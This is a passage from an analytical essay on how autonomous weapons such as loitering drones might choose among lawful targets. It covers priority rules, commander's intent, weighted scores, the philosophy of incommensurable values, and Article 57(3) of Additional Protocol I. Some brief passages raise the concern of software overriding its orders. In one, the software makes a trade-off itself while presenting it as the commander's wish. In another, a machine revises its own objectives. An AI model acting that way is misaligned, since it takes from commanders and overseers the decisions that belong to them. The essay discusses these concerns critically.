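Staff can soften the priority rule with limits. They might order the drone to stop firing at the launcher once the chance of destroying it reaches 75 percent, or to ignore any shot with less than a 30 percent chance. These limits are sensible and prevent the worst results, but they let a small difference in probability change the drone's choice completely. With a 30 percent floor, a launcher that the drone has a 31 percent chance of hitting takes precedence over everything else, while the drone ignores one at 29 percent. Whoever chose 75 percent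 has also made a trade-off between the two aims, though only at that one point, by deciding that further certainty about the launcher is worth less than a shot at the radar.

Another approach is to go down the list, firing one munition at each target. The first Golden Horde test seems to have worked this way, with two bombs and the two highest-priority targets. Under this rule, the drone would fire one munition at the launcher and one at the radar. That is often reasonable, but it is still a guess about what the commander wants, because the ranking leaves out how much more the launcher matters. In the earlier worked example, the best plan could use zero, one or two munitions on the launcher, depending on its value, even if it ranked first in every case.

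### Hart on the open texture of rules

The best-known account of how rules leave cases open is in *The Concept of Law* (1961), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In his example, a rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. General words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe where people can reasonably disagree about whether they apply. Hart called this the open texture of rules.

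Hart gave two reasons why rules leave some cases open. The people who make rules cannot foresee every combination of facts, and they have not decided what they want to happen in the cases they did not foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from the park wanted peace and quiet, but may never have considered whether to give up some of that for children with toy cars.

Both reasons apply to the drone's orders. The drone might find a launcher under tow in the middle of a supply convoy. The commander may not have foreseen this, so the order doesn't settle whether the vehicle ranks first, as a launcher, or third, as part of a convoy. More importantly, the commander may never have decided how much of the air campaign to give up for one platoon. If so, the drone can't find the answer by interpreting the order more carefully.

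The Pentagon's directive is also unclear about semi-autonomous weapons, because it does not specify how closely a person must define the group of targets. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026, describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and it is unclear whether the drones may still hunt them one by one. The White House had by then given the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, and the article calls on the Pentagon to settle cases like this.

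Software tends to hide these doubts. When a judge decides whether a toy car is a vehicle, everyone can see that the case is doubtful. A drone's recognition software may give a 60 percent probability that the object under tow is a launcher, and if the cut-off is 50 percent, the drone treats it as one. This case is just as doubtful, but someone settled it months earlier by choosing the cut-off or labelling the training images, probably without thinking about convoys.

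The cancelled raid poses a different problem. The target is clearly a radar, but the drone has been given the rule without its purpose. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller raised a similar case in a 1958 reply to Hart, in which citizens want to put a working wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but keeping it out would do nothing for the peace of the park. Fuller concluded that people cannot sensibly apply even a clear rule without knowing its purpose.

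### Finer rules and default rules

Better rules can close several of these gaps. An expiry time on the radar's top ranking, set to the hour when the bombers were due, would have prevented the failure after the cancelled raid, provided the drone arrived after that hour. Staff can also add tie-breaks and minimum odds, and decide in advance which headquarters prevails. They can run the rules through simulations to find problems, as the Golden Horde team did when it drew up its playbooks.

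However, simulations reveal only the problems that occur in the scenarios someone has written. If ten yes-or-no facts matter about each of three targets, there are more than a billion possible situations. A few good rules can cover all of them, but nobody can check that the results make sense in every one. Automated testing can check far more situations than a human staff could, though someone still has to define what counts as a bad result.

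Extra rules also create new conflicts. A rule that protects the platoon may conflict with one that saves munitions for the radar, even if each is sensible alone. Staff can add a rule for resolving such conflicts, but Hart pointed out that rules for interpreting other rules also use general words, so they too have doubtful cases. If staff keep adding exceptions about how many radars outweigh a launcher, and at what odds, they will end up with something very close to a table of values.

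A default rule ensures that the weapon has an instruction in every case. In the first Golden Horde test, for example, the team had not planned for the loading error, but the bombs still fell on a point that people had chosen beforehand. A falling bomb has to land somewhere, so it needs a default. A drone has more options because it can circle, return to base or ditch in an empty field.

A default to hold fire is not neutral, because it leaves the platoon under attack. A default also takes effect only if the software detects that the ordinary rules have failed. It would help when a target is unlisted or two orders conflict, but not after the cancelled raid or when strict priority makes the drone attempt a one-in-a-million shot. In those last two cases the ordinary rules still produce an answer, so the software detects no failure.

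### Commander's intent

Armed forces explain the purpose behind their orders so that officers can adapt when the orders no longer fit the situation. A statement of commander's intent might read, "Keep the enemy's guns off the river crossing until our troops are over." An officer given this statement would attack a launcher that was shelling the crossing, even if it was not on the target list. If the officer also knew that the radar ranked first only because of the raid, he or she would move it down the list on hearing that the raid was cancelled.

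In January 2026 the Pentagon opened the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, with prizes of up to $100 million. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the software should turn a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, into "machine execution". Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs one of the sponsoring groups, wants people to command in plain language, stating the effects they want along with constraints, timing and priorities. He also wants the human always to understand what the system is doing and why. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported on 19 November that the Pentagon will publish the results when the challenge ends.

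"Intent" has a wider meaning here than in doctrine. A commander who tells the software "search the valley and hit radars first" has given it a task and a ranking, but no reason for either. If the ranking was meant to support a raid and the raid is cancelled, the software could follow the order perfectly and still attack a radar. Its instructions need to include the raid, both as the reason for the ranking and as a plan that may change.

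Given that information, current language models could probably work out that a cancelled raid makes the radar less urgent, because the inference is not difficult. Knowing the commander's intent could therefore let machines as well as people resolve several cases that the rules leave open, particularly unlisted targets, doubtful categories and rules that have lost their purpose.

A statement of purpose helps much less when purposes compete. Suppose the commander says, "Protect our forward troops and clear the way for the air campaign." The launcher matters for the first purpose and the radar for the second, so the statement doesn't settle which one the drone should strike. The commander could rank the purposes, but that ranking would have the same problems as a ranked list of targets. The commander may also have no view for the software to infer about how much risk to the platoon is acceptable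 in order to destroy a radar. If the software chooses anyway, it has made the decision itself, even if it presents the choice as the commander's wish.

Relying on the commander's intent also makes a weapon harder to predict. Staff can read a ranked list before launch and work out much of what the weapon will do. If the software may depart from the list whenever it infers that the commander would want it to, staff have to trust that inference. One compromise is to let the software depart from the ranking but never from the no-strike list or the boundaries of the zone. This limits the harm from a bad inference, though the software could still leave the platoon to be shelled.

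### Asking a person

When the rules don't settle a case, the best remedy is often for the drone to ask someone. A person at headquarters may know that the raid is off, and can telephone the brigade about the platoon. The commander can also decide a case they had not considered before, which no inference from the order can do for them.

The last Golden Horde test showed that part of this is practical, since the ground station gave the bombs a new target while they were falling. But the message went from people to the weapons. A weapon can request help only if it detects that it needs help, which raises the same problem as with defaults, because the drone that has not received word of the cancelled raid has nothing to trigger a request.

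The communications link may also be down. The V2U, a Russian drone that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous in 2025, can operate where jamming blocks radio control, according to Just Security. Forces build such weapons partly because they expect to lose contact, so a plan that relies on asking for instructions will tend to fail in the conditions the weapon was built for. Staff therefore still have to set a default rule for what the drone should do if nobody replies within, say, thirty seconds.

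The number of drones also limits how much time the operator has for each question. The orchestrator software is meant to let a single operator direct a mixed fleet. If that operator has twenty drones and each sends one question every five minutes, a new question arrives every fifteen seconds. The operator could answer at that rate, but probably not if each answer required a telephone call to the brigade. It therefore makes sense to save questions for cases where the stakes are high and the rules conflict, though identifying those cases takes another set of rules.

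### Whether human soldiers do any better

Human soldiers also work under incomplete orders. A pilot with two bombs and three targets has a ranked list too, and may be out of contact. If gaps in the rules were enough to make it wrong to send an autonomous weapon, it would also be wrong to send the pilot. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a machine's rules must be complete before an armed force may use it.

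People can also fill the gaps badly. A tired pilot may misread what the commander wanted, or may save the platoon because a friend is serving in it, even when doing so harms the campaign too much. It would be unfair to compare machines with an ideal officer who always understands what the commander meant.

One remaining difference is that the pilot knows more than the software. The pilot has heard the briefing, knows people in the platoon and may have noticed that the bombers never took off. None of this is in the order, but it helps the pilot see when the order no longer makes sense. This gap will probably narrow as software gets more information and reasons about it better, so it is a weak basis for a permanent objection to machines.

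The timing of the decision is a more lasting difference. A pilot who breaks a tie between the launcher and the radar does so deliberately and can see what is at stake, though the pilot may still choose worse than the drone's programmer did. The drone breaks the same tie by following a setting that someone chose earlier, or a tendency that it acquired in training. The programmer who had the software take the first target in memory may have had no idea that this would one day decide whether a platoon came under fire.

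Copies of the same software also fill a gap in the rules in the same way. A hundred drones with identical software and similar readings will all attack the radar, whereas a hundred pilots facing the same tie would not all choose alike, and some would probably get it right. The great advantage of uniformity is that engineers can correct a mistake in every copy at once, which they can't do with pilots. The Golden Horde team found its loading error after one flight and had fixed it by the next. But until someone notices a mistake, every drone repeats it, and an enemy who notices first can exploit it, for instance by switching on cheap decoy radars whenever its launchers are about to fire.

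## Combining objectives in a single score

The usual alternative to strict priority is a weighted sum, which lets a large gain on one objective make up for a small loss on another. Staff score each option on each objective, multiply each score by a weight that sets how much that objective counts relative to the others, and add up the results. According to *Pareto Optimization or Cascaded Weighted Sum* (2022), this is probably one of the most common ways to judge options against several objectives.

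Suppose the drone has one munition left and is equally likely to hit the launcher or the radar. Staff have scored both targets from 0 to 10 on two objectives. The launcher scores 9 for protecting friendly troops and 2 for helping the air campaign, while the radar scores 1 and 8. If w is the weight on protecting troops and 1 − w is the weight on the air campaign, the target values are:

- launcher: 9w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 7w
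- radar: w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 7w

The two scores are equal when w, the weight on troops, is 3/7, or about 0.43. The drone attacks the launcher if w is higher and the radar if it is lower.

A score like this covers choices that a ranked list leaves open, such as whether to attack one launcher or six radars, or whether to take a poor shot at one target or a good shot at another. Unlike a single value that a planner has adjusted by hand, it also shows how much each objective contributes to the total, so anyone can see the reasons for the score and dispute the weights.

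However, a weight means little without the scale it applies to. If staff began scoring the air campaign from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10 and kept the same weights, the air campaign would count ten times as much. A commander who wants the troops to count for 60 percent therefore also needs someone to define a score of 10, which could mean thirty lives saved or only the best result available that day.

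### Where the weights come from

The commander can set the weights before the mission. Few people can say offhand whether the right weight is 0.4 or 0.5, so analysts often ask them to compare two objectives at a time, as in the well-known analytic hierarchy process. The commander might answer that protecting troops is three times as important as the air campaign and four times as important as slowing the enemy's advance, and that the air campaign is twice as important as slowing the advance. These answers don't quite agree, because three times two is six, not four. The method produces a compromise, with weights of about 62, 24 and 14 percent. The inconsistency also suggests that the commander hasn't fully made up their mind.

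Analysts can also work backwards from past choices to estimate the weights. Suppose that in an exercise the commander chose the launcher over the radar, with the scores given above. If the commander was following a weighted sum, the weight on troops must be above 0.43. If the commander also passed over a mortar scoring 6 and 1 for a bunker scoring 2 and 7, the weight must be below 0.6. A few dozen choices like these could narrow the range a good deal.

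But people sometimes choose without having a preference. Wang (2025) points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that someone who picks one option may have preferred it all along, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it after thinking it over. The record of choices looks the same in each case. If the commander made half of those choices arbitrarily because time was short, the analysts would be deriving a precise weight from decisions that did not reflect one. They would do better to ask the commander for reasons as well.

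Engineers sometimes set the weights themselves. Wang describes them doing this for driverless cars, adjusting the weights on safety, comfort and progress until the car performs well in test scenarios. Nobody claims that the resulting weights are a defensible ethical judgement about who should bear risk. The method works tolerably for cars because most people can recognise good driving. It is much less clear what a good choice between a platoon and an air campaign would look like on a test range.

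People can also choose among results instead of weights. Wang cites a study by Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for sharing donated livers across the United States. For each policy they recorded total deaths, regional differences in access and the distance organs travelled. They could then rule out any policy that did worse than another on some measure and no better on the others, and left the choice among the remaining policies to policymakers.

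Military staff could similarly simulate a thousand flights before a mission with the weight on troops at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and show the commander how many platoons came under fire and how many radars survived at each weight. This is probably the best of these methods because the commander sees what effect the weights would have. Its usefulness still depends on how closely the simulated flights resemble the real one.

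### An attempt to take the weights from data

In July 2025, Taylan Akay, Harrison Tolley and Hussein Abbass of the University of New South Wales proposed calculating the weights from simulation data. Their paper, *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, is mainly about testing. A simulation can run through far more situations than a person could judge one by one, so the commander approves the ethical measures beforehand, a formula sets the weights, and the commander chooses among a few options at the end.

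Their worked example has an autonomous weapon facing a lightly armoured enemy formation, with no known civilians nearby. They considered two attributes, force protection and proportionality, in two scenarios. Force protection is more prominent in the first, and the second is more ethically complex. They drew 1,200 random samples, 300 for each pairing of scenario and attribute, instead of simulating any fighting. The first scenario averaged 15 on force protection and 4 on proportionality, and the second averaged 8 and 10. They then tried three ways of calculating the weights.

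| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Score of scenario 1 | Score of scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information content | 0.54 | 0.46 | **9.94** | 8.92 |
| Information gain, using an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | **9.86** |
| Information gain, using data alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | **9.5** | 9.0 |

Two methods rank the first scenario higher and one ranks the second higher. The methods rank scenarios for using a weapon rather than targets, and a higher score means the weapon suits that kind of situation better. But Akay and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous system could use the same approach to decide whether to fire at a target, so it matters what determines the rankings.

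If w is the weight on force protection, the first scenario scores 4 + 11w and the second scores 10 − 2w. The first therefore ranks higher only when w is above 6/13, or about 0.46. The information-content method sets w less than 0.08 above this threshold, so a modest reduction would reverse its ranking.

All three methods start from variance, which measures how much an attribute's scores differ across situations within a scenario. The first scenario accounts for 74 percent of the total variance in force protection, and the second for 26 percent. For proportionality, the shares are 20 and 80 percent. The premise is that an attribute deserves less weight if its variance is about the same in every scenario, because it then does little to distinguish the scenarios.

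The formulas do not fit this premise very well. The information-content method uses entropy, which is highest when the shares are equal, so it gives the most weight to the attributes that should get less under the premise. If the variance in proportionality were split evenly between the scenarios, the weight of proportionality should fall, but it would rise from 0.46 to about 0.55, enough to rank the second scenario first.

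The second method gives an attribute more weight the further the data depart from an expert's expectations. The expert expected a split of 70 to 30 for force protection, which was nearly right, so force protection got a weight of only 0.07, though the expert may have considered it vital. The third method always gives each attribute a weight of 0.5 when there are only two, because its formula produces the same number for both. The two-to-one result is therefore weak evidence about which scenario suits the weapon better.

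The scales are also a problem here, because the paper defines its scores as running from 0 to 1, but the averages in the example run from 4 to 15. If we divide each average by the larger of the two for that attribute, the first scenario scores 1 and 0.4, and the second scores 0.53 and 1. The weights stay the same, because they depend only on shares of variance, but all three methods now rank the second scenario first.

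Better formulas could fix these faults, but the premise that an objective should get less weight when it varies little is itself doubtful. Akay and colleagues apply it to casualties, reasoning that if they are high in every scenario, they vary little. If every plan would kill exactly 40 people, casualties can't help anyone choose between the plans, but a weighted sum already handles that case because it subtracts the same amount from every plan's score. Lowering the weight has an effect only when casualties differ, and then it makes the difference count for less. If one plan would kill 40 people and another 38, the variation is small, but lowering the weight would give less importance to saving two lives.

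Measuring variance within each option also misses differences between options. If one plan always leads to ten deaths and another always leads to fifty, neither death toll varies from one situation to the next, yet forty more people die if the second plan is chosen.

Akay and colleagues accept that information is not the same as importance, but they assume that the commander has built importance into the measures by approving the range of each one. If so, it is natural to add the measures with equal weights, because any other weighting would upset the balance the commander approved.

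### Balanced plans that no weights select

A weighted sum may never select some reasonable plans, even if the commander is happy with the weights. Suppose the drone has three plans, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on protecting troops and helping the air campaign. If protecting troops has weight w and helping the air campaign has weight 1 − w, the weighted scores are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, at least one of the first two plans scores 5 or more, so the balanced plan never wins.

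Yet neither of the other plans beats the balanced one on both objectives. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software for exploring such trade-offs, calls options like this "unsupported", the standard term. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, warns that weighted sums tend to select extremes. A planner who gradually raised the weight on troops from 0 to 1 would see the drone switch from one extreme plan to the other at 0.5, and might conclude that no compromise existed.

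When only the totals matter, there is a good argument for rejecting the balanced plan, as a weighted sum does. If a hundred drones face this choice and half follow each extreme plan, they average 5 on both objectives, which is better than the balanced plan's 4 on both. The argument is less persuasive for a single drone, or for a platoon that gets no protection because the drone overhead happened to be one of the fifty that helped the air campaign.

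Other formulas, such as the weighted Chebyshev rule, can find the balanced plan. This rule multiplies each plan's shortfall from the best possible score on each objective by that objective's weight, then chooses the plan whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. If 10 is the best possible score, the balanced plan falls short by 6 on both objectives, while each extreme plan falls short by 10 on one, so the rule selects the balanced plan for any weight on troops between 0.375 and 0.625. According to *Optimization Over the Pareto Front of Nonconvex Multi-objective Optimal Control Problems* (2023), varying the weights under this rule can reach every efficient option, including those that a weighted sum misses.

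The Chebyshev rule also gives odd results. With equal weights, it ranks (4, 4) above (10, 3.9), giving up six points on one objective to gain a tenth of a point on the other. Akay and colleagues remark that non-linear methods have overcome the weaknesses of weighted sums, though their own example uses a weighted sum. Non-linear methods do find more of the options, but someone still has to decide how much a bad result on one objective should matter when the other result is good, and that is as much a value judgement as choosing the weights.

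### Whether the aims share a scale

All these formulas assume that someone can put a soldier's safety and the progress of an air campaign on one scale. In *Hard Choices* (2017), the philosopher Ruth Chang defines values as incommensurable if no common scale can measure them, but she stresses that incommensurable things can still be easy to rank. For example, we can judge that saving thirty soldiers matters more than destroying a spare tyre without having a unit of value. Some authors use the word more narrowly, for two options when neither is better and they are not equally good.

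A weighted sum gives each target a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. If there are pairs of targets where neither is better and the two are not equally good, no single score can represent them correctly, however carefully staff choose the weights.

The main argument that such pairs exist is the small-improvement argument. Suppose a commander has studied the launcher and the radar and can't find that attacking either would be better. Two crates of shells might also be standing beside the launcher, close enough for the same munition to destroy them. The argument then runs:

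1. Destroying the launcher is neither better nor worse than destroying the radar.
2. Destroying the launcher and the crates is better than destroying the launcher alone.
3. Destroying the launcher and the crates is not better than destroying the radar.
4. If the launcher and the radar were equally good targets, anything better than the launcher would also be better than the radar. By 2 and 3 this is not so, and they are therefore not equally good.
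5. The launcher is therefore neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the radar.

The second premise is hard to deny, assuming that destroying the crates as well has no drawbacks. The third is plausible because two crates of shells seem too trivial to settle a choice between helping a platoon and helping an air campaign. Yet with a single score, the crates settle that choice whenever the two targets are otherwise tied. If the launcher and the radar are both worth 7 and the crates add 0.1 to the launcher's score, the drone attacks the launcher.

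The first premise is the most open to attack, because one target may be better without the commander knowing which. Chang replies with the example of someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier, then adds whipped cream to the pie and still finds neither tastier. This person can hardly be ignorant of how the desserts taste to them. That seems right about desserts, but it applies poorly to targets. A commander's own judgment doesn't settle whether the radar matters more, and the commander may well not know something important, such as whether the bombers could get past the radar anyway.

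Better information might not remove the difficulty, though. Wang cites Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, and argues that the choice would have stayed hard even if the student had known exactly how each option would turn out. Similarly, a commander might know for certain that sparing the launcher would lead to four soldiers' deaths and that sparing the radar would delay the campaign by two days, and still not find either loss worse.

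Chang's own explanation is that such options are on a par, meaning that they are comparable and neither is better, but they are not equally good. In her account, their values differ by some amount, but the difference favours neither option. Options tend to be on a par when they have roughly similar value overall but are very different in kind, like a career in law and a career in philosophy. A small improvement to one doesn't settle the choice, but a large enough one does. If the launcher threatened three thousand soldiers instead of thirty, the commander would probably stop hesitating.

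Others think that such options are incomparable, meaning that no relation of value holds between them. Chang argues against this by comparing the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. We can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, starting with Michelangelo and ending with someone clearly worse than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and a slight difference in creativity is surely too small to turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. But this argument may have the same flaw as the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

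### The reply that the comparison is only vague

A rival view holds that these comparisons are vague. Elson's *Incommensurability as Vagueness* uses baldness as an example. Suppose Hank has fewer hairs than Henry, but they cover his whole head, while Henry's are thicker and grow in a ring. There may be no definite answer to who is balder, because nobody has fixed how much thickness makes up for how many hairs. Elson calls this a vague "exchange rate". The exchange rate between a platoon's safety and the progress of a campaign may also be vague, in which case it is indeterminate which target is better.

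On this view, the argument fails at its first and third premises. It is indeterminate whether the launcher is better than the radar, so it is not true that the launcher is neither better nor worse. Adding the crates leaves the comparison indeterminate. *The small improvement argument* (2008) makes this objection, saying that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words like "better than".

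The philosopher John Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. He relies on what he calls the collapsing principle. In simplified form, if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then it is true that A is better than B. Erik Carlson offered a counterexample in which Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect that clearly counts. Alf is the better speaker, but it is unclear whether speaking well is part of being a good philosopher. Beth is certainly not the better philosopher, but there may be no definite answer to whether Alf is. Elson finds such cases decisive, and *Incommensurability and Vagueness* also questions Broome's argument.

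Elson defends the vagueness view without the principle. Vague comparisons certainly exist and can explain most of what is puzzling about these choices, so anyone who adds a fourth relation like parity has to show why it is needed. Chang replies that it would always be reasonable to settle a merely vague choice arbitrarily, and hard choices don't seem to be like that. This reply relies on how such choices feel, and they may feel hard just because so much is at stake. For targets, the vagueness view seems more likely, since "matters more to the operation" is plainly vague. But few philosophers regard the dispute as settled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in 2025, treats both views as live positions.

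### What a machine should do when neither target is better

The dispute matters because the views lead to different instructions for the drone.

| View | How the launcher and the radar compare | What the drone should do |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equal, but nobody knows which | Act on the best estimate |
| Vagueness | There is no definite answer | Attack either |
| Incomparability | No relation of value holds between them | Attack either, though reason favours neither |
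| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | Ask a person to decide, according to Chang |

The last row causes the most trouble for an autonomous weapon. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, argues that a machine may toss a coin when its options are uncertain, incomparable or indeterminate, but not when they are on a par. When options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them, and Chang holds that this commitment gives the person a new reason to choose it. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang thinks a machine might predict that commitment but could never make it. Chang therefore wants machines to recognise hard choices and pass them to people. The McCusker Institute, announcing a lecture by Chang in August 2026, reported that work on such systems was under way.

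A drone that has lost contact can't pass the choice to anyone. In her earlier paper, Chang accepts that a person can also rationally "drift" into one option without committing to it, and this may offer a solution. If an officer cut off from headquarters may drift into attacking the launcher, it is hard to see what is so wrong with a drone tossing a coin between the same two targets.

The commander could instead commit in advance, for example by ordering the drone to favour the platoon in close cases. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, doubt that such commitments work for robots. A robot programmed always to prefer one option no longer recognises the choice as hard. The preference also creates new hard cases, such as a choice between the launcher and a slightly more valuable radar. And they question whether designers have the standing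 to commit on other people's behalf, comparing this to making a meeting's decision before the meeting takes place.

Laitinen and Sahlgren's point about standing is stronger against a programmer than against a commander, who has the authority to commit forces in advance and routinely does so. Their objection that new hard cases would arise is fair, but most rules produce some, and a commander may reasonably accept them. They themselves think it worth considering whether a robot could treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough and toss a coin.

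To do any of this, the drone must first detect that a choice is hard. Wang suggests giving a machine several sets of weights, each a reasonable balance of the objectives. If the same option scores highest under every set, the machine chooses it. Otherwise, the choice is hard. Suppose the drone uses weights of 0.35, 0.5 and 0.6 on protecting troops. With the original scores, the radar scores higher under the first weight and the launcher scores higher under the other two, so the drone treats the choice as hard. Raising the launcher's score for protecting troops from 9 to 9.2 does not change this, as we would expect from the small-improvement argument. If destroying the launcher helped the air campaign more, and scored 6 on it instead of 2, the launcher would score higher under all three weights.

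The proposal is attractive because it doesn't depend on who is right about parity. Someone who attributes hard choices to vagueness can treat each set of weights as one way of making "better" precise. Wang has not tested the idea and expects it to be slower and require more resources than a single score. Whoever chooses the sets also decides which choices count as hard. With weights of 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, for example, the drone would have attacked the launcher without treating the choice as hard.

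A machine still has to act when a choice is hard. *The Specification Trap* (2025), a paper on the limits of giving AI systems fixed values, lists three ways to do so, which are to apply hidden weights, break the tie arbitrarily, or leave every such decision to a person. It treats all three as failures, and holds that arbitrary tie-breaking abandons the claim to follow human values. That objection to tie-breaking seems too harsh. If the drone has ruled out every target that the commander would think worse, and tosses a coin between the two that remain, the commander's values have still largely determined the choice.

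Wang considers a more ambitious approach, in which the machine resolves hard choices by revising its own objectives, as people sometimes do when they think a decision over. Wang doubts this would be wise, because a machine that can change its objectives may end up with ones nobody wanted, and because perhaps only people should make some of these trade-offs. Both concerns are strongest when the machine is a weapon.

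A drone that may attack either target also needs a rule against switching between them. Suppose it flies towards the launcher and then diverts to the radar, which is no worse a target. Meanwhile the launcher moves under some trees, where it is slightly harder to hit but still no worse a target than the radar, so the drone turns back. Each switch was permissible, but the drone has used fuel and now has a worse shot at the launcher than it had at the start. Elson calls this kind of sequence "value-pumping". Broome's answer is that someone who turned down an option has also turned down any worse version of it, unless they disown the earlier decision. A simple way to apply this could be to instruct the drone to keep its first target unless a clearly better one appears.

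## What law and just war ethics say about choosing among lawful targets

Choosing between the launcher and the radar by coin toss is harder to defend if a family lives beside the launcher. The law of armed conflict protects that family by banning some attacks outright and, in one narrow situation, by requiring the attacker to prefer a particular target among those that remain. Just war theory, the branch of moral philosophy about when and how to fight, covers much of what the law leaves open, but philosophers disagree on several points that affect how the drone should choose.

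### Proportionality as a limit on each attack

Proportionality, the ban on excessive civilian harm, counts only a military advantage that is "concrete and direct". Whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker could foresee, not on the outcome. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) includes indirect harm, however distant or delayed, if it is reasonably foreseeable. For example, this would cover deaths in a hospital after a strike cuts its electricity.

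Suppose that attacking the launcher with one munition would kill two civilians on average, attacking the radar would kill one, and attacking the convoy would kill none. If none of these figures is excessive, all three attacks are lawful, and proportionality gives the drone no reason to prefer one over another.

Turning the rule into a ranking by civilian deaths per unit of military advantage would put an empty truck in the desert above a command post with one civilian next door, because zero deaths divided by any advantage is still zero. The law doesn't require that order, and no commander would want it.

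The proportionality limit is also loose. Zając (2023), in a philosophical study of autonomous weapons and proportionality, points out that the treaty drafters chose the word "excessive", so close cases are not violations. The legal philosopher Adil Haque thinks the moral standard should be stricter, and that soldiers should not carry out any attack that is not clearly proportionate. Haque's standard would rule out more of the drone's targets, but it would not rank the rest.

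Proportionality interacts with the ranking when several strikes belong together. Some states want the military advantage judged for an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this where the strikes form one limited operation, such as when loitering weapons hunt radars as part of an attack on an air-defence system. Unrelated strikes must each pass the proportionality test.

Suppose bombers can get through a valley only if all four of its radars are destroyed. Drones destroy three, killing a civilian each time, and then divert to attack a launcher. The route stays closed, so the strikes that killed three civilians have achieved very little. Those strikes were still lawful if the plan was sound when they began, but a rule for diverting drones should take account of whether the value of earlier strikes depends on completing the plan.

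### Article 57(3) and a "similar" advantage

Article 57(3) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, is the rule that ranks lawful targets. If an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one whose attack would probably endanger civilian lives and property least. For example, if an attacker could silence a headquarters either by cutting a telephone line in open country or by bombing an exchange in a city, the attacker must cut the line.

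The ICRC also lists this as a rule of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. The United States, which has not ratified the Protocol, has disputed that the rule is customary. The general duty to take feasible precautions is better established. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005), in *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, found that state practice makes it binding in civil wars as well as wars between states.

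To see how the article works, suppose the drone has one munition left and the targets have these values.

| Target | Value | Chance of destroying it | Expected value destroyed | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 12 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 2 |
| Radar | 7 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 1 |
| Convoy | 6.5 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 0 |

If only military value mattered, the drone would attack the launcher. Under Article 57(3), the choice depends on how close two advantages must be to count as similar, and the treaty gives no figure. The radar offers about 93 percent of the launcher's expected value and the convoy about 87 percent. If "similar" means within 5 percent of the best, the drone should still attack the launcher. At 10 percent it should attack the radar, and at 15 percent the convoy.

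Software that compared these targets two at a time would rank them in a circle. If military values within 10 percent of each other count as similar, the radar is similar to the launcher and safer for civilians, so it ranks above the launcher. The convoy is similar to the radar and safer still, so it ranks above the radar. But the convoy is not similar to the launcher, so the launcher ranks above the convoy on military value. The software can avoid this by first finding the target with the highest military value, keeping every target within 10 percent of it, and then choosing the one in that group that is safest for civilians.

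If two identical launchers threaten the same platoon, one in a field and the other beside a clinic, and the drone can hit either equally well, the article clearly requires it to attack the one in the field. But if the launcher were worth 30, its expected value would be 15, which is clearly not similar to 5.6, so the article wouldn't apply and only proportionality would protect the people nearby.

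The figures may also be more exact than the estimates behind them justify. The Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* (2025) notes that scholars often examine civilian harm but have not analysed military advantage thoroughly. If staff can estimate advantage only to within 20 percent, they have no good reason to treat 6.0 and 5.6 as different. It seems sensible to make the margin for "similar" at least as wide as the likely error, which would also protect more civilians.

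It is harder to say whether "similar" means similar in amount or in kind. If the advantages have to be of the same kind, the article never applies to a choice between destroying the launcher to protect a platoon and destroying the radar to help an air campaign. This reading fits the wording quite well, because the rule concerns an attacker who wants one advantage and has several ways of getting it. The article would then settle choices among targets that serve the same aim, but would not resolve conflicts between aims.

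There is still a good moral case for applying the idea more widely. If a commander has thought it over and finds neither the launcher nor the radar a better military target, choosing the one that endangers fewer civilians gives up no military advantage the commander can identify, and is certainly better than choosing at random. A civilian's life matters enough to settle a hard choice, even if a small military improvement, as with the two crates of shells, may not.

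The article also groups danger to lives with danger to property but gives no rule for weighing one against the other. If one attack would probably kill a person and the other would leave twenty families homeless, somebody has to decide which is worse. Zając doubts that such questions have exact answers.

### Verifying targets the operator has never seen

All of this assumes that the targets are in fact lawful. Article 57 also requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that each target is a military objective. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that passed the earlier checks.

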